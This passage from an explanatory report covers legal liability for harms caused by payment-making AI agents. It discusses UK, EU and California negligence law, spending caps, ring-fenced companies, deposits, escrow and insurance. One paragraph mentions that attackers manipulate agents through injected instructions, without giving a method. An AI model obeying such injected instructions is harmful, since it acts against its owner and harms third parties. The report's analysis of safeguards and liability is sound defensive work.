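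The taskforce means only that the agent's own choice doesn't usually break the causal link between somebody's carelessness and the harm. The greenhouse owner still has to prove the carelessness. If the firm had taken reasonable care in testing the agent and checking the coordinates, and the pilot had also done nothing wrong, the owner would probably have to bear the 20,000 himself, because English law generally leaves a loss with the person who suffered it when nobody is at fault.

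Negligence law gives much less protection against purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it couldn't make while the power was off.

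A claimant can recover financial loss only if the defendant assumed responsibility to him in a special relationship, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. That article covers the January draft, but Mishcon de Reya describes the taskforce's position as largely unchanged in the final version.

The fruit grower would probably fail this test if he merely read a public website. He might pass it if the firm had sent him the warning knowing he would use it to time his harvest. Even then, the firm would have a better defence if it had clearly labelled the warning as unreviewed AI output. The borrowers have never dealt with the firm, so they would probably bear their own losses. The firm could therefore owe 20,000 USDC for the greenhouse and nothing for the other two, although the cap treated all three payments alike.

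If the firm has to pay, it can try to recover the money from its suppliers. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most of these claims. Where there is no contract, the developer of a narrow application is more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, which will rarely be liable for uses it couldn't foresee. The developer's risk also grows with the system's autonomy, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

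A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because their customers can claim against them, while the model company's terms may prevent them from passing the claim on. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model has the same problem. If the model company's contract limits damages to one year's fees, and those fees are 1,200 USDC, the firm can recover at most 1,200 of the 20,000 from the model company.

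### The EU and California

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A private individual whose greenhouse the drone destroyed could claim against the agent's manufacturer if a defect in the agent caused the crash. A firm that built the agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

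The directive wouldn't help the other victims because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It also excludes damage to property used only for work, so a commercial grower couldn't claim for a greenhouse either. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

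The UK's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower still. In the UKJT's view it generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as the drone. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the Act should cover software by itself.

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The firm could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crash, or that the pilot caused it.

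The section doesn't create a new right to compensation for financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area. The borrowers would have to overcome the same rule.

### The cap as evidence of care

Liability usually depends on carelessness, and the firm can cite its cap as evidence of care only for harms that the cap makes smaller or less likely. In the greenhouse case, a court would ask whether anybody checked the coordinates, and a limit of 500 USDC a day is irrelevant to that. With the liquidated loans, the size of the purchase caused the damage, so a limit on trades is a sensible precaution. The firm would still have to explain why it allowed 500 when 400 was enough to move the price.

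A cap could help the deployer more if an attacker manipulated the agent. The UKJT thinks a deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the deployer should have prevented the misuse. Attackers have tricked agents with injected instructions often enough that a firm can hardly claim to be surprised. A firm that enforced limits in code would have a stronger case that it took the danger seriously than one that only told its agent to be careful.

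A badly set cap counts against the firm only if a better one would have prevented the loss. Suppose an employee types one zero too many, so the cap is 5,000 USDC a day instead of 500. The error makes no difference in the greenhouse case, because the 40 USDC payment would have gone through under either cap. But suppose the agent books a crop-spraying helicopter for 4,000 USDC and sends it to the wrong farm, where it ruins an organic crop. The correct cap would have stopped that booking, so the farmer's lawyer would base the claim mainly on the typing error.

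In US cases, claimants may also cite a firm's internal AI policies as evidence of how much care it should have taken, according to Hogan Lovells. If a firm's policy requires a person to approve every payment above 100 USDC, but its smart account lets the agent spend 500 without approval, a claimant could argue that the firm knew what was reasonable and didn't do it. Hogan Lovells concludes that companies should still have policies, but should make them realistic and follow them.

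A cap is also evidence that the firm expected its agent to make mistakes with money, which may weaken an argument that the harm was unforeseeable. This is a poor reason to go without a cap, because the risk is well known anyway and a firm that gave its agent unlimited access to money would probably look far more careless.

The firm should record how it chose the cap, who approved it and what tests it ran. The blockchain may show when somebody changed the cap, but not why. A&O Shearman explains that if a defendant failed to keep relevant records, an English court may draw inferences from the gap or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The firm could also rerun the agent in a simulation with a lower cap to show whether that would have prevented the loss.

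### Singapore's guidance on limits

English courts are likely to consider industry guidance when they decide what a reasonable owner would have done. Singapore launched one of the first detailed guides to deploying agents in January 2026. The current edition is the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in May and updated in June. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

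Several of IMDA's recommendations bear on a spending cap:

- Enforce limits through access controls or other fixed rules where possible, instead of relying on prompts.
- Require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for actions that may trigger liability. IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval.
- Refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.
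- Before deployment, attempt actions that the rules forbid, to check that the limits work.
- Monitor the people who approve requests. If they almost never reject anything, they may have stopped reading.

The second recommendation is the most useful for harm to others because it covers more than the size of a payment. Hiring a drone for 40 USDC could trigger liability, so a firm following IMDA's advice would have a person check that booking, even if it let the agent buy 400 USDC of weather data without approval. Since the rule can't be based on amounts, the firm would have to sort the agent's possible actions by what could go wrong, then program the ordering software to require approval for the dangerous ones.

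IMDA includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that sets a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and specifies which employee records the agent may use and which expense claims it may accept. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. If base salaries came to 40,000 USDC and the margin were 5 percent, the ceiling would be 42,000 USDC. A ceiling based on the month's task is easier to defend in court than a round number that somebody chose a year ago. The case study illustrates good practice, but it gives no figures for errors or losses, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

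IMDA also accepts that some risk will remain after a company has set every sensible limit, and asks the company to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. A court could disagree with the company's decision, particularly if other people bear most of the risk.

### A company that holds only the capped sum

The firm could try to limit what victims can take by setting up a separate company for the agent. Suppose this company owns the smart account, holds 1,000 USDC and places every order. If the greenhouse owner wins damages of 20,000 against the company, he can take only the 1,000 and anything else the company owns. The firm loses its investment, but as a shareholder it normally owes nothing more. English law has treated a company's debts as its own since *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), even if one person owns nearly all of it.

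English courts rarely look past the company to its owner. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption limited this to cases where someone deliberately uses a company to evade a legal obligation they already have. Setting up a company in advance to contain future claims isn't evasion in that sense. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that a corporate group may arrange its business so that future liabilities fall on a particular member. If the firm emptied the company's account after the crash, insolvency law could let the greenhouse owner get the money back.

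US law varies by state. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make him personally liable. California's courts give inadequate funding more weight. In *Minton v Cavaney* (1961), after a girl drowned in a public pool, the state's Supreme Court treated the pool company's tiny capital as a ground for holding someone behind it responsible. A company with 1,000 USDC and no insurance might resemble that pool company if its agent could easily cause a loss of 20,000 USDC.

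Claimants more often get around the company by suing the shareholder for its own carelessness, because limited liability doesn't protect it from such claims. If the firm's staff chose the model, wrote the instructions and ignored the alerts, the greenhouse owner can sue the firm directly. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers pursue an English parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's mine, because the parent had arguably taken part in managing the relevant activities. Lavy told the Law Gazette that in practice "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". If that user is really the firm, the separate company gives it little protection.

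To get the protection, the company would need directors who actually make the decisions about the agent, its own accounts, and enough money or insurance for the risks it takes. Regular suppliers might also demand a guarantee from the firm. This would probably cost more than it is worth for an agent that spends at most 500 USDC a day on data.

### Shavell's argument about injurers who can't pay

If the company does protect the firm, the firm has less reason to prevent harm. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who can't pay for all the harm he might cause ignores the part he would never have to pay for, so he takes too little care.

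Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a loss of 20,000 USDC, and that having somebody check its riskier orders costs 300 USDC a year and reduces the chance to 1 percent. The checks cut the expected annual loss by 800 USDC, from 1,000 to 200, so they are clearly worth the 300 USDC if everybody's losses count.

The owner's calculation depends on how much a victim can take. If the owner must pay for any harm the agent causes, careless or not, the figures are:

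| Most that a victim can take | Expected payment without checks | Expected payment with checks | Saving from the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 USDC | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 7,500 USDC | 375 | 75 | 300 |
| 20,000 USDC | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The checks cost 300 and save an owner 4 percent of the amount at risk. An owner with the full 20,000 at risk saves 800 and will buy them, but one with only 1,000 at risk saves 40 and will skip them. The checks are worth buying when a victim can take more than 7,500 from the owner, since 4 percent of 7,500 is 300.

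A negligence rule gives owners a slightly stronger incentive to do the checks. An owner who does them isn't careless and so owes nothing, which saves him the whole expected payment in the second column. That saving exceeds the 300 cost of the checks once a victim can take more than 6,000 from him. But an owner with 1,000 at risk saves only 50, so he still has no financial reason to do them.

A good cap is weak evidence that the owner has taken care to protect other people. Even a company with only 1,000 USDC has a reason to set its cap carefully, because the cap protects its own money. But it has almost no financial reason to protect strangers by paying for the check on the drone's coordinates.

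Shavell assumes that owners consider only the money they might have to pay, but they may also care about their reputation, their regulators and the people they might hurt. Limited liability also encourages people to start useful businesses, because it protects their homes if an accident happens. These objections are fairly strong for a well-known firm with regular customers, but weak for an anonymous owner who can abandon a wallet address after an accident and start again with another.

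### Deposits forfeited on proof of harm

The agent's owner could lock up money that a victim can claim. If the firm's separate company put 20,000 USDC into a deposit contract, the greenhouse owner would be sure of payment once he proved his claim, and the company would again have a reason to pay for the checks. The agent's key must have no control over the deposit.

Ethereum already uses deposits on a large scale. A validator, who helps run the network, must lock up at least 32 ether, and the network destroys part of it if somebody submits certain contradictory messages that the validator signed. No person has to judge the case, because the signatures prove the offence. (The network destroys the money and doesn't compensate any victims.)

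The deposit contract can't determine who broke a greenhouse or what the repairs should cost. Somebody has to decide, such as a court, an arbitrator or an online panel that can instruct the contract to pay. Kleros, one such panel service, draws its jurors from people who have staked its token and rewards those who vote with the majority. Jurors therefore have a reason to vote as they expect others to, and that vote may be wrong if the evidence is difficult. Bribing a panel may also be worthwhile if the deposit is large.

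Surety bonds are an older equivalent of deposits. California requires licensed building contractors to have a $25,000 bond, which pays customers and certain others if the contractor breaks the licensing law. No comparable scheme appears to be in general use for harm that AI agents cause to outsiders.

If the company could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on its money, locking up a deposit of 20,000 USDC costs it 1,000 a year, as much as all the harm the agent is expected to cause without checks. A deposit of 7,000 would cost 350 a year and, together with the company's own 1,000, would put 8,000 at risk. That is enough to make the checks worthwhile, but a victim who lost 20,000 would still be 12,000 short. Once one victim has taken the deposit, the next gets nothing until somebody refills it.

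How long the deposit stays locked also matters. An English claimant usually has six years to sue for negligence. If the company can withdraw its money after one year, the deposit protects only people who discover the harm and prove it before then.

### Escrow until delivery

In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. If the agent orders a dataset for 400 USDC, the contract either pays the seller on delivery or refunds the smart account after a deadline. The 400 USDC should count against the cap when the agent funds the escrow, since the agent can't withdraw it at will.

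Wang's proposed protocol supports this arrangement. Each side's agent signs the terms of the order, and an escrow contract can verify both signatures, so neither side can later change the terms alone. Wang also cites a design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which buyer and seller both put down deposits to discourage cheating. Escrow has long been used in house sales and online marketplaces, but Wang's paper reports only software tests and a plan for evaluating the protocol, with no data from real trades.

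The choice of who confirms delivery affects both sides:

- If the buyer confirms, a dishonest buyer can take the data and refuse to release the money.
- If the contract checks the file's hash against one that the seller published, it can confirm that the right file arrived, but not that the file is any good.
- If an arbitrator decides, he can examine the data, but his fee may exceed the price of a small order.

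Escrow would help the firm avoid paying for an empty file. It wouldn't help the greenhouse owner, the fruit grower or the borrowers, because they weren't parties to any of the agent's purchases. The drone pilot could deliver perfect photographs and collect the 40 USDC from escrow even if the drone had broken the greenhouse.

### Insurance

Liability insurance is the only one of the three that people routinely use to cover accidental harm to strangers. The insurer decides whether the policy covers a claim. If the firm or the victim disputes the result, a court or arbitrator decides. These decisions don't require proof on a blockchain. The firm also pays a yearly premium instead of locking up the whole 20,000 USDC.

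Insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer monitors what the owner does. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium for full cover is 1,000 USDC a year without the checks on risky orders and 200 with them. The owner saves 800 in premiums by spending 300 on the checks, so he has the same incentive as if he could pay the whole loss himself. But if the insurer can't tell whether an owner does the checks, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the incentive disappears. Spending records on a blockchain would help an insurer confirm that a cap is in place, but not that a person reads the orders.

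Owners with too little money to cover the harm their agents might cause have little reason to buy insurance. A company with only 1,000 USDC to lose expects to pay 50 a year without insurance, so even the premium of 200 is a bad deal for it. Shavell's argument is therefore often used to support compulsory insurance, like the insurance drivers have to buy. Requiring it for agents would mean identifying their owners, which is difficult if an agent needs only a new key to start trading.

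Insurance for AI is available, but coverage varies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI errors. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so an owner can't assume that an ordinary business policy covers an agent.

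Even without such an exclusion, an ordinary liability policy mainly covers injury and damage to property. It might pay for the greenhouse but not for the grower's lost income or the borrowers' liquidated loans. The firm would need professional liability cover for bad forecasts, and might struggle to find any for an agent's effect on token prices. Each policy also has a maximum payout. If the agent's mistakes caused ten losses of 20,000 in a year and the policy paid at most 100,000, the firm or the victims would bear the other 100,000.

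The firm also has to describe its controls accurately when it applies for insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If the firm told an insurer that its 500 USDC cap covered every token in the account, when the cap covered only USDC, the firm could lose its insurance after an expensive accident.
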